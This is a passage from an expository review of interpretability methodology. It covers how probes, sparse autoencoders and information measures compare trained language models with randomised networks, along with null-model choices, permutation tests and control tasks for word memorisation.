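Heap and colleagues agree with much of this. They state that some latents from trained models clearly come from learned computation, and that their results do not show otherwise. They think the usual metrics do not capture the "abstractness" of a latent, and they propose token entropy as a first substitute, which measures how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. High entropy alone does not make a latent abstract, because a latent that fires on an arbitrary mixture of tokens also has high entropy. Token entropy was consistently high in their control model, which received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding. Anyone who claims that trained networks have richer features therefore still needs a measure of richness, preferably one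 chosen before looking at the latents.

The model may not use the richer structure. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. Methods that analyse one layer's activations in isolation seem likely to find features of the activations. Suppose that a layer encodes colour and shape along perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with separate latents for "red" and "square" needs a total activation of 2 to describe a red square. A single "red square" latent pointing between the two directions needs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined latent, even if later layers read colour and shape separately.

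In the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the author agrees that this argument is not conclusive. It is still a reason to give evidence about downstream effects more weight than a readable list of latents. Training may well have produced colour and shape directions that a random network lacks, but the autoencoder could still describe them in terms the model does not use.

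### Studying what is left over

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, object to comparing total accuracies at all. They imagine activations that record a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous, as "love" is between noun and verb. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of the words in a text have one possible tag and the other 20% are evenly split between two. A probe that reads only word identity gets 90% right. A probe on the imagined activations gets the ambiguous 20% right and has to guess the rest. If it guesses correctly 30% of the time, its total is 44%.

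A probe given both word identity and the activations gets everything right, which is 10 points better than with word identity alone. Subtracting the two separate scores misses this contribution, because the activations alone score 46 points lower than word identity. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe the baseline and the activations together, and attribute to the activations only the improvement over the baseline.

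Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, apply similar reasoning to sparse autoencoders. Training rewards an autoencoder for low average error, and some short runs of tokens are more than a million times as common in text as others. Activations also tend to resemble those the current token produces without context. An autoencoder can therefore reduce its error most by devoting latents to common tokens and phrases, and Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that many latents reflect these frequencies more than anything interesting in the model. They add a table with one vector per token to reconstruct the token, so that the latents can describe what the context adds.

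Their argument also explains how a trained network can contain a lot of learned structure and still produce uninteresting latents. The relevant frequencies are those in the autoencoder's training text, and they have the same effect whether or not the language model is trained.

A trained network's vector for "dog" contains learned information, such as its closeness to "puppy". A table with one entry per token absorbs this along with the word's identity, so the remainder leaves out some of what the network learned. The remainder can also contain structure that training did not produce, such as the average of earlier tokens that attention computes in a random network. A researcher therefore has to measure the remainder in a random network before crediting it to training.

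### Why inherited information might be no confound

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from a definition. They take probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a label $T$, such as a part of speech, and an activation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's expected loss is always at least as large. Subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this account, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure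 and one that learns the task.

The next step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that no function of some data can be more informative about a label than the data were. A network's activations are a function of the sentence $S$. If we write $R(S)$ for all the activations that the sentence produces, then

$$I(T;R(S)) \le I(T;S)$$

Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. This assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so an exact coincidence has practically no chance of occurring. (They ignore computer rounding.) It follows that some function turns the activations back into the sentence. Applying the inequality to that function gives $I(T;S) \le I(T;R(S))$, and the two quantities must be equal, which means the activations contain exactly as much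 information about syntax as the sentence did.

This proof does not depend on training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proved that random transformers also keep different inputs distinct, so an untrained network's activations have the same mutual information with any label as a trained network's. If mutual information is the right measure, subtracting inherited information as contamination makes no sense, because all the information in the activations comes from the text, with or without training.

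Subtracting a baseline does not help either. If the baseline is the word $W$ on its own and the probes are perfect, what remains is

$$I(T;S) - I(T;W) = I(T;S \mid W)$$

which is how much a sentence reveals about the label beyond what the word reveals. As Pimentel and colleagues put it, a perfect probe gives insights about language and not about the representations. The answer would be the same for every network that keeps its inputs distinct.

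Heap and colleagues mention a related defence of sparse autoencoders, which is that preserving or amplifying sparse structure is itself a simple computation, so an autoencoder that finds readable latents in a random network may describe the network accurately.

Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes are far from perfect. In theory, a probe can get at least as much information about a word's part of speech from activations as from a fixed vector for the word. On Basque text, however, their probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty when given the activations of multilingual BERT, and only 0.29 bits when given fixed word vectors. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. So the information may all be there, but some forms of it are much harder for a probe to use than others.

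### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues accept the proof but reject the definition, because they don't think the goal of probing is to estimate mutual information. They point out that a code that assigns each sentence a unique integer has the same mutual information with any label as BERT's activations do, although the activations are obviously more useful.

Their other example is an encrypted document. Suppose half the documents in a collection are about politics and half are about sport, so the uncertainty about a document's topic is 1 bit. An encrypted copy has the same mutual information with the topic as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to any realistic reader. Decryption adds no information in the technical sense, but it makes the existing information usable, and a network may do something similar with a sentence.

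Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already supplied a measure for this. The researcher first chooses a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions that the reader may use to turn data into probabilities for the labels. All linear probes would be one such family. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can reach:

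$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

V-information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the reader gets to see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for seeing nothing. The family must include the option of ignoring $X$, which guarantees that V-information is never negative. It is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent, and it equals mutual information if the family contains every possible function. If a linear probe gives the correct topic a probability of 95% for every original document, the remaining uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.95$, or 0.07 bits, and the originals contain at least 0.93 bits of usable information about the topic. The encrypted copies contain roughly none.

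Computation can therefore increase V-information, although it cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this does not contradict the data-processing inequality, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses V-information to compare networks' representations. It observes that a representation can contain a lot of information about a label but little usable information if the encoding is highly nonlinear.

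The two sides partly agree. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define ease of extraction, and named the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible exception to the lack of attempts. They still worry that ease is hard to define. An MLP with one hidden layer can approximate practically any function if it is wide enough, so the number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of how easy a property is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and do not claim to know the correct family. The larger the family, the closer V-information comes to mutual information, and the smaller any difference between a trained and a random network can be.

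Random layers can create usable information without any training. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 1 or −1 at random, and let the label be whether they are equal. A linear probe on $a$ and $b$ minimizes its expected loss by giving both answers a probability of 50%, so the V-information is 0 bits. Now add one hidden unit with random weights, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ with $z = w_1 a + w_2 b$. Since $2\,\text{ReLU}(z) - z = |z|$, a linear probe that reads $a$, $b$ and the hidden unit can compute $|z|$. This is $|w_1 + w_2|$ if the inputs are equal and $|w_1 - w_2|$ if they differ, so the probe can separate the two cases perfectly, and the V-information is 1 bit. Measuring V-information can therefore show that a network's processing makes a difference, but attributing that difference to training still requires a comparison with random weights.

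### Nothing remains after conditioning on the whole text

The sentence $S$ determines the activations $R$, so once we know $S$, $R$ gives no further information about the label $T$. That is, $I(T;R \mid S) = 0$, for both trained and random networks. We therefore cannot isolate what a network learned by removing everything that comes from the input, because nothing would remain.

Restricting the probe changes this only partly. Hewitt and colleagues define what activations add for a given family and baseline $B$ as

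$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

This can be positive even if $B$ is the whole input. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the random unit adds 1 bit for a linear probe that already receives both inputs. But the amount depends on what the probe could not compute from $B$ alone, and it falls to zero as the probe family grows to include every function.

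Any separation therefore involves choosing which input statistics to remove. Suppose that in some text "love" is a noun half the time, always after "their", and a verb the other half, always after "they". Removing token identity leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its part of speech, which a network can resolve by using the previous word. Removing bigrams leaves no uncertainty, because the two words together determine the part of speech. But it also removes all trace of the network's ability to use "their" to interpret "love", which is the sort of thing we would want to call learned computation.

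### Where the views part

The views differ first on which null to use. If the random network is the baseline, the choice of weights to randomise matters a great deal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives, including resetting a single block and using a partly trained checkpoint, and each suits a different question.

Researchers disagree about what probes detect. Some worry that probes memorise words, so they use control tasks, which give each word a random label, to see how much a probe could achieve that way. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language. Researchers also disagree about what is lost when token identity is removed. Removing it is a sensible correction if the network merely carried the word forward, but a serious loss if the interesting part of what the network learned was about individual words.

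The main question for sparse autoencoders is whether any of the usual scores distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that auto-interpretability scores separated the two well in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, but that the gap narrowed in their own experiments as the models grew. If it narrowed because the scores are coarse, finer scores should separate trained and random networks in larger models too.

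The same uncertainty affects claims about geometry, such as the angles between concepts or the shapes that activations form. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenge a prominent account of how language models arrange concepts by getting similar results from random inputs to the analysis. A geometric pattern that also appears with random inputs may come more from the properties of high-dimensional space than from anything the model learned.

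## Choosing the randomised network to compare with

In the film-review example, how much of the trained model's score we attribute to training depends on the random network's score of 68%. But "the same model with random weights" can mean several different networks, and they won't all score 68%. Statisticians call the comparison case a null. A useful null removes what the claim is about and leaves everything else unchanged, so the right choice depends on the claim.

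### Redrawing the weights

The simplest null is the step-0 model, the network exactly as its developers initialised it. These weights are not public for most models, but the developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, released them along with checkpoints from the rest of training. Comparing a trained model with its step-0 version tests whether training as a whole, including changes to the embedding table, made a difference.

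One objection is that training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) follows 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm of the parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, and faster in later layers. Size alone can change what a random network does. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so multiplying the query and key matrices each by four would spread the scores out by a factor of 16. Attention that was nearly uniform could then concentrate on a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suspect that such differences in norm explain why, on some measures, their step-0 models were further from the trained models than other random networks were.

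To make the randomised networks, Heap and colleagues calculate the mean $m$ and variance $v$ of the entries in each trained weight matrix, then draw every entry of a new matrix from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. If the matrix has $N$ entries, the new matrix's expected sum of squares is $N(m^2 + v)$, the same as the trained matrix's. Redrawing therefore keeps the norm about the same but discards the arrangement of the entries.

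A redrawn matrix with the same norm can still act very differently from the trained one. In the extreme case, a trained 768-by-768 matrix with mean zero might respond to only one direction. The redraw responds to all directions, but its largest stretch is about $2/\sqrt{768}$, or 7%, of the original's. Shuffling the trained entries keeps their exact values but loses their arrangement, just as redrawing does. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests how much the values alone contribute, using models trained on simple abstract data before ordinary text. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed nearly all the benefit of this initial training, except that models trained on sorting kept some of it.

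Norm growth is also a product of training, so a matched redraw keeps one effect of training. The step-0 model is therefore the better null for a claim about training in general, and the matched redraw is better for a claim that the arrangement of the weights matters. Heap and colleagues also use a version of the redraw that keeps the trained embedding table and the trained matrix that turns final activations into word predictions, which is the null for a claim that the layers in between contribute something.

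The scale of the redrawn weights matters. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) built 156 untrained networks from the architectures of eight trained models. They kept the trained embeddings and drew the weights of the blocks (a block is one attention part plus one MLP) with standard deviations from 0.005 to 1. They ran 96 long documents through each network. At each layer, they measured how far a document's average activation lies from that of the other documents, relative to the variation among its own tokens, and the number of directions over which that variation spreads.

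Most networks with small weights collapsed, meaning that in the later layers the tokens of a document differed little and in only a few directions. With large weights, most became noisy, with documents hard to tell apart and variation in many directions. The researchers counted 58 networks that collapsed, 90 that became noisy, and only 8 that ended up mostly in the region that trained models occupy. In networks whose normalisation layers kept their standard settings, the change from collapse to noise occurred at a weight standard deviation between 0.014 and 0.04. The usual default of 0.02 lies in that range, so two studies that use it on different architectures may get very different nulls. A probe for a document's topic would probably do well on a collapsed network and badly on a noisy one, so training would appear to have less effect when the collapsed network is the null.

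Papers also differ in what they count as random. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a comparison at "full randomization" for a vision transformer, but the normalisation layers, the position embeddings and the matrix that produces the queries, keys and values all keep their trained values. Treating this network as untrained would underestimate the effect of training.

### Changing something smaller

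Heap and colleagues' control model keeps all the trained weights and changes the input. Each occurrence of a token gets a new vector of Gaussian noise as its embedding, so "dog" never has the same vector twice. Any structure that remains cannot come from word identity. The control is useful for checking whether a score drops to chance when there is nothing consistent to find, but it cannot isolate the effect of training because the trained layers are still there.

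Resetting a single block tests whether that block matters. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) distinguishes between returning a layer to its own starting values and giving it a fresh random draw. The fresh draw is the stricter test, because the trained weights may still resemble their starting values. In both cases, the later blocks receive activations unlike those they had in training. If a probe on a later block does worse, the cause may be this mismatch rather than the loss of something the reset block had computed.

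Partly trained checkpoints help to show when in training a finding appears, but they don't always progress evenly from untrained to trained. In Pythia-1.4B, Song and colleagues found 89% of the later-layer measurements in the region typical of trained models at step 0, almost none at step 256, and the vast majority by step 512. On the two measures used, the untrained network was therefore closer to the finished one than the network at step 256 was. The researchers think this was a coincidence, because the step-0 activations were still drifting steadily from layer to layer and happened to be passing through the region.

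A random rotation leaves the network unchanged and multiplies every activation by the same random orthogonal matrix $Q$. This keeps all lengths and angles, since $(Qx)\cdot(Qy) = x\cdot y$. Replacing a linear probe's weights $w$ with $Qw$ then gives exactly the same predictions, so a rotation is useless as a null for linear probes. It is suited to claims about individual neurons or dimensions. *Network Dissection* (2017) counts the visual concepts that match single units in AlexNet, an image classifier, and the count fell as the rotation increased. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the experiment on a newer classifier, ResNet-50, with the same result. As expected, rotation caused no such drop in a modified version with no activation function at that layer, because the activation function works on each coordinate separately and so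 gives the coordinates a special status.

Shuffling the labels also leaves the network unchanged. The researcher assigns the labels to the texts at random and refits the probe, which tests whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the result. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses shuffled labels for this purpose, and a second null to test whether any typical direction in the activations would have the same effect. In the film-review example, a probe fitted to shuffled labels would score about 50%. The trained network's 80% and the random network's 68% are both higher, so beating shuffled labels is not evidence that a result depends on training.

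The table lists which of the five sources of structure each null keeps.

| Null | Input text | Architecture and tokenizer | Trained embeddings | Later trained layers | Analysis method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0 weights | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Matched redraw | Yes | Yes | Mean and variance only | Mean and variance only | Yes |
| Matched redraw, embeddings kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mean and variance only | Yes |
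| Trained weights, fresh noise for each token | Length and position only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One block reset | Yes | Yes | Yes | All but one | Yes |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Random rotation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffled labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The nulls in the last two rows keep everything on the list, but rotation removes the alignment with individual coordinates, and shuffling removes the link between texts and labels. Only the first three nulls, and to some extent the partly trained checkpoint, can support a claim about training as a whole or about all of the later layers.

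### The permutation test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its formula, $p = (k+1)/(B+1)$, to any null that involves random draws, where $B$ is the number of draws and $k$ is the number that score at least as high as the trained network. Each draw goes through the entire analysis, including fitting the probe.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula includes the 1s. If the trained network were another draw from the null, its score would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. Without the 1s, the formula would give $p = 0$ whenever the trained network ranked first, and no correction for multiple tests can raise a zero. In their genetics example, with 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes and no real effects, about 30 genes would get a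 p-value of exactly zero. The same would happen in a test of 30,000 latents.

With $B = 100$, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, or 0.0099. If four random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $p$ is 5/101, just under 0.05, and if five do, it is 6/101, just over. A hundred draws may be too few for running several tests at once. Someone who tests all 12 layers of a model and divides the 5% threshold by 12 needs a $p$ of 0.0042 or less, which takes at least 239 draws.

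*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that these tests need not take much compute, since the language model needs no retraining and some nulls require a single forward pass or less. Sparse autoencoders take more compute because each random network needs a new autoencoder. With a single random network, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/2. Such a comparison can still be informative if random networks are known to give very similar scores, but it is not a significance test.

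The test also treats the trained network as fixed, so a small $p$ applies only to that network, not to the training recipe. A claim about the recipe requires several trained networks. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) compared five small models trained on children's stories with three random ones, scoring each on how well its activations predict brain recordings. On one set of recordings, the average score was 0.122 for the trained models and 0.064 for the random ones, and every trained model scored higher than every random one. Three of eight models can be chosen in 56 ways, so a two-sided rank test gives $p = 2/56$, or 0.036. But Parra's main analysis, a t-test corrected for 12 comparisons, gave $p = 0.145$, so even a near-doubling of the score can fail to reach significance with so few networks.

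Conversely, a gap of little practical interest can have a huge $Z$, a common measure of effect size. $Z$ is the gap between the trained network's score and the average null score, divided by the standard deviation of the null scores. This standard deviation is often small because random networks of the same design often score very similarly. If it is 0.002, a gap of 0.05 gives a $Z$ of 25. If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, the p-value is 0.0099 whether $Z$ is 5 or 25. A paper should therefore report the gap in its original units as well as $Z$ and $p$.

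Reporting the value measured in the randomised network also matters. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine of the smallest angle between two sets of activation directions in models that process images and text. With noise as input, the cosine was 0.745 to 0.987 in four trained models, and 0.615 to 0.736 after their weights were redrawn at random. The paper concludes that the inflated values come from training and are not a generic property of the architecture. That conclusion seems too strong, because training added between 0.08 and 0.35, and all four models reached most of their trained value without it.

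### Four experiments with random networks

The first experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses BERT, an older language model, with fully random weights. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's token activations. They then calculated the principal components at every layer and correlated each one with the sentiment of the sentence. Some components had correlations with $p$ below 0.05, but with 300 sentences this takes a correlation of only 0.11, which accounts for little more than 1% of the variance. The experimenters deliberately did not correct for multiple tests and don't expect these correlations to survive a correction. A simple probe on the same activations also scored above chance. This result is harder to dismiss, because a random network preserves traces of words such as "dreadful".

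The other three experiments use the permutation test with $B = 100$ and tenfold cross-validation, in which the probe is tested on each tenth of the data after training on the rest.

| Task | Trained model and data | Null | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 IMDb sentences | All weights random | No layer significantly above the null |
| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | All weights random | Only the middle layers above the null |
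| Latitude and longitude | Pythia-160m, place names | Trained embeddings, random blocks | Final layers above the null, $Z \approx 25$ |

In the sentiment task, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin. But if the significance threshold was the usual 5%, then at each layer at least five of the 100 random networks matched the trained one. The gap between the trained and random networks tended to widen in later layers. It is surprising that the random networks did so well, because Vargas and colleagues found a difference of 28 points between trained and random GPT-2 on the sentiment of tweets. The two experiments differ in the model, the texts and the number of labelled examples, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

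For parts of speech, the trained model's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and it beat random networks by a much smaller margin than it beat always guessing the most common tag. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the other layers contain it even though training adds nothing detectable there.

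The third task tests a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. The experimenters averaged the activations over the tokens of each place name and fitted a linear regression to predict its coordinates. They measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variance in location that the regression explains. The trained embeddings alone reached about 0.45, possibly because fragments such as "ville" and "berg" are good clues to the country. With random blocks, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was highly significant by the final layers. The paper concludes that the model eventually learns to encode space beyond what is in the embeddings.

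To conclude that the trained blocks add spatial information, we also need to see the last layer score higher than the embeddings. If the trained blocks passed the embeddings through unchanged, the last layer would score 0.45, which is 0.07 above the random blocks. That difference would be highly significant if the null scores are as close together as the $Z$ values suggest. It would arise because random blocks make the embeddings harder to read, which is different from doing no computation.

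### What the test cannot settle

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail. Estimation error covers ordinary statistical problems, such as results that vary between random seeds or a failure to correct for multiple tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. For example, a linear map with an $R^2$ of 0.45 leaves more than half of the variance in location unexplained, however small its p-value. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth failure is measuring one thing and making a claim about another, such as taking a successful probe as evidence that the network computes the probed property.

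Standard statistics deal with estimation error, and comparison with random networks exposes many mismatches between what was measured and what is claimed. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem, so it calls beating a random network a low bar. Its example is a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output is still always correct with B switched off, so one could explain the network by A alone. The same argument works for B. Both explanations fit perfectly and would easily beat a random network, but neither is right. The experimenter has to intervene to discover this. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1, but the explanation that relies on B alone predicts 0.

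A result can also fail the test because the null is faulty. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, compared directions in activation space with random directions drawn to have the same covariance as the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions point along it. Two directions therefore needed a cosine above 0.995 to be more similar than 95% of random pairs, a threshold hardly any real relationship could reach. Reblitz-Richardson recommends dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before drawing the random directions. In Qwen, this raised the effective number of directions in the activations from 1 to 39.

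## Does a probe read the representation or memorise words?

A probe can score well even on a network with random weights by memorising a label for each word. Memorisation may also account for part of a high score on a trained network, and researchers have devised several controls to measure how much.

### Untrained networks with many labels and with few

Zhang and Bowman encountered the problem while comparing ways to train LSTMs, recurrent networks common in language processing before transformers. They trained some on language modelling, translation and other tasks, and left one untrained. Their probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted either a word's part of speech (one of 45 tags) or its CCG supertag (one of 1,327). A supertag describes how a word combines with its neighbours, so "ran" has different supertags in "she ran" and "she ran the office".

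The table shows accuracies in percent, first with all the labelled sentences (about 40,000) and then with 1% of them. The baseline assigns each word its most common tag in the labelled data.

| | Part of speech, all labels | Part of speech, 1% | Supertag, all labels | Supertag, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag per word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
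| Best trained LSTM | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, the untrained network scores only 3 points below the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points below it on supertags. With 1% of the labels, its scores drop by about 19 points on parts of speech and 23 on supertags, which puts it below the baseline on both tasks, though only just on supertags. The trained network's scores drop by 2 and 9 points.

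Zhang and Bowman argue that the probe memorised configurations of words. An untrained LSTM's activation at "love" contains traces of "love" and the words around it. With enough examples, the probe can learn that "love" after "their" is a noun and "love" after "they" is a verb. But the untrained network's vectors for "love" and "hope" are unrelated, so nothing the probe learns about "their love" helps it with "their hope". It has to see each combination separately, and 400 sentences contain few of them. In a trained network, similar words have similar activations, so what the probe learns from one phrase carries over to others.

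The scores on the untrained word vectors, before the LSTM adds any context, fit this explanation. A probe trained on all the labels got 90% of the parts of speech right from these vectors, the same as the baseline, so it had in effect learned the baseline's lookup table. Adding context raised this to 94%. With 1% of the labels, however, adding context lowered the score from 79% to 74.5%, as one would expect if neighbouring words help only when the probe has seen them together before.

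Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation directly and found that neighbouring words are easiest to recover from untrained networks. Trained networks preserve the words less well but predict the tags better, so their lead on tags can't come from easier access to neighbouring words. The probes on trained networks may also memorise, though.

### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise from a trained network. In a control task, each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) gets one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. The labels come from the same set as in the real task. This is one possible labelling of two short sentences:

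| Sentence | Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| They love their dog | they | pronoun | adverb |
| | love | verb | preposition |
| | their | pronoun | noun |
| | dog | noun | verb |
| Their love faded | their | pronoun | noun |
| | love | noun | preposition |
| | faded | verb | noun |

"Love" is a verb in one sentence and a noun in the other, but its control label is "preposition" in both. No network could have learned from text that "love" is a preposition, so a probe can only get this right by recognising the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

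$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang mainly probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and its parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. The control version of the parent task attaches every occurrence of a word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, with the rule chosen at random for each word type.

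| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parent word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent word | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large MLP can memorise an arbitrary label for nearly every word, so its 97.3% on parts of speech is weak evidence that ELMo has organised words by part of speech. The linear probe is almost as accurate on the real labels and memorises much less, though its 71.2% on random labels is still high. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not make the part-of-speech MLPs more selective, but reducing the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy. For parent words the MLP is 3 points more accurate than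 the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about sentence structure may be available only to nonlinear probes.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The next table uses a linear part-of-speech probe to compare ELMo's two layers with an untrained LSTM that reads ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
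| Untrained LSTM on trained word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher on accuracy, and layer 2 scores 5.4 points higher on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1's accuracy may be higher because the probe can identify words more easily there, but they do not conclude which layer represents parts of speech better.

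Nearly all of the reversal comes from the control scores, which differ by 6 points between the layers. Suppose one layer stores a word's part of speech and its identity in separate coordinates, and another stores only the part of speech. A probe could score 97% on the real task with either layer. On the control task it might score 95% with the first and 15% with the second, so the selectivities would be 2 and 82, although both layers represent parts of speech equally well. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust the probe's score as evidence, but it doesn't show that the layer lacks the property.

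Word identity also becomes harder to read with depth in recent models. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes recover the input token very accurately from the earliest layers and less well from the middle ones. But those middle layers had the highest rates of what the paper calls lexical failure, so the words may still influence a layer even when a linear probe has trouble recovering them.

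### Selectivity on a random network

The untrained LSTM in the last table has a selectivity of 20.6, so positive selectivity does not show that the layers have learned anything. Its selectivity is probably positive because ELMo's trained word vectors already place words with similar uses close together, which makes real tags easier to learn than random ones.

*Probing via Prompting* measures selectivity on GPT-2 with all weights random, including the embeddings. It compares two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. This method trains a prefix of 200 vectors to put before the text and takes the label from GPT-2's next-token prediction.

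| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Most common label | 12.6 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 6.6 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, about 20 points, which would make it the worst at separating information in the model's representation from what the probe learns. On the random model, it barely beats always guessing the most common label, which would make it the best. The paper resolves this conflict by questioning the assumption that only the probe can learn the control task's random labels. The representation also affects the control score, which falls by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting when the model's weights are random.

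This seems to contradict Zhang and Bowman, who found that untrained networks preserve words better. Their networks had two recurrent layers, though, while the linear probe here reads the last of GPT-2's 12 layers, where random updates may have made the token's own vector a small part of the activation. The probes here also had only one pass through the labelled data. Either difference could explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

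The same table gives a good reason to use control tasks and random networks together. The linear probe's selectivity is 41 points on the trained model but only 3 on the random model, because on the random model the real and control tasks both amount to little more than recognising the word and recalling its label. A probe that only memorised words would not produce that difference. Small selectivities need careful interpretation, since always guessing the most common label gives a selectivity of 6 points without using any activations.

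### The case against control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task removes ambiguity. "Love" always has the same control label, whereas the real task requires using context to tell whether it is a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table that gives each known word its label and guesses the most common label for new words. If 4% of the test words are new and the most common label covers 15% of them, this table scores $1 - 0.04 \times 0.85$, or 96.6%, with no learned parameters. Pimentel and colleagues doubt that such an unnatural task is a good standard for a task on real language.

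They also object that choosing probes for high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising words, which they regard as part of knowing a language. They would choose the most accurate probe, because they want to estimate mutual information, not V-information.

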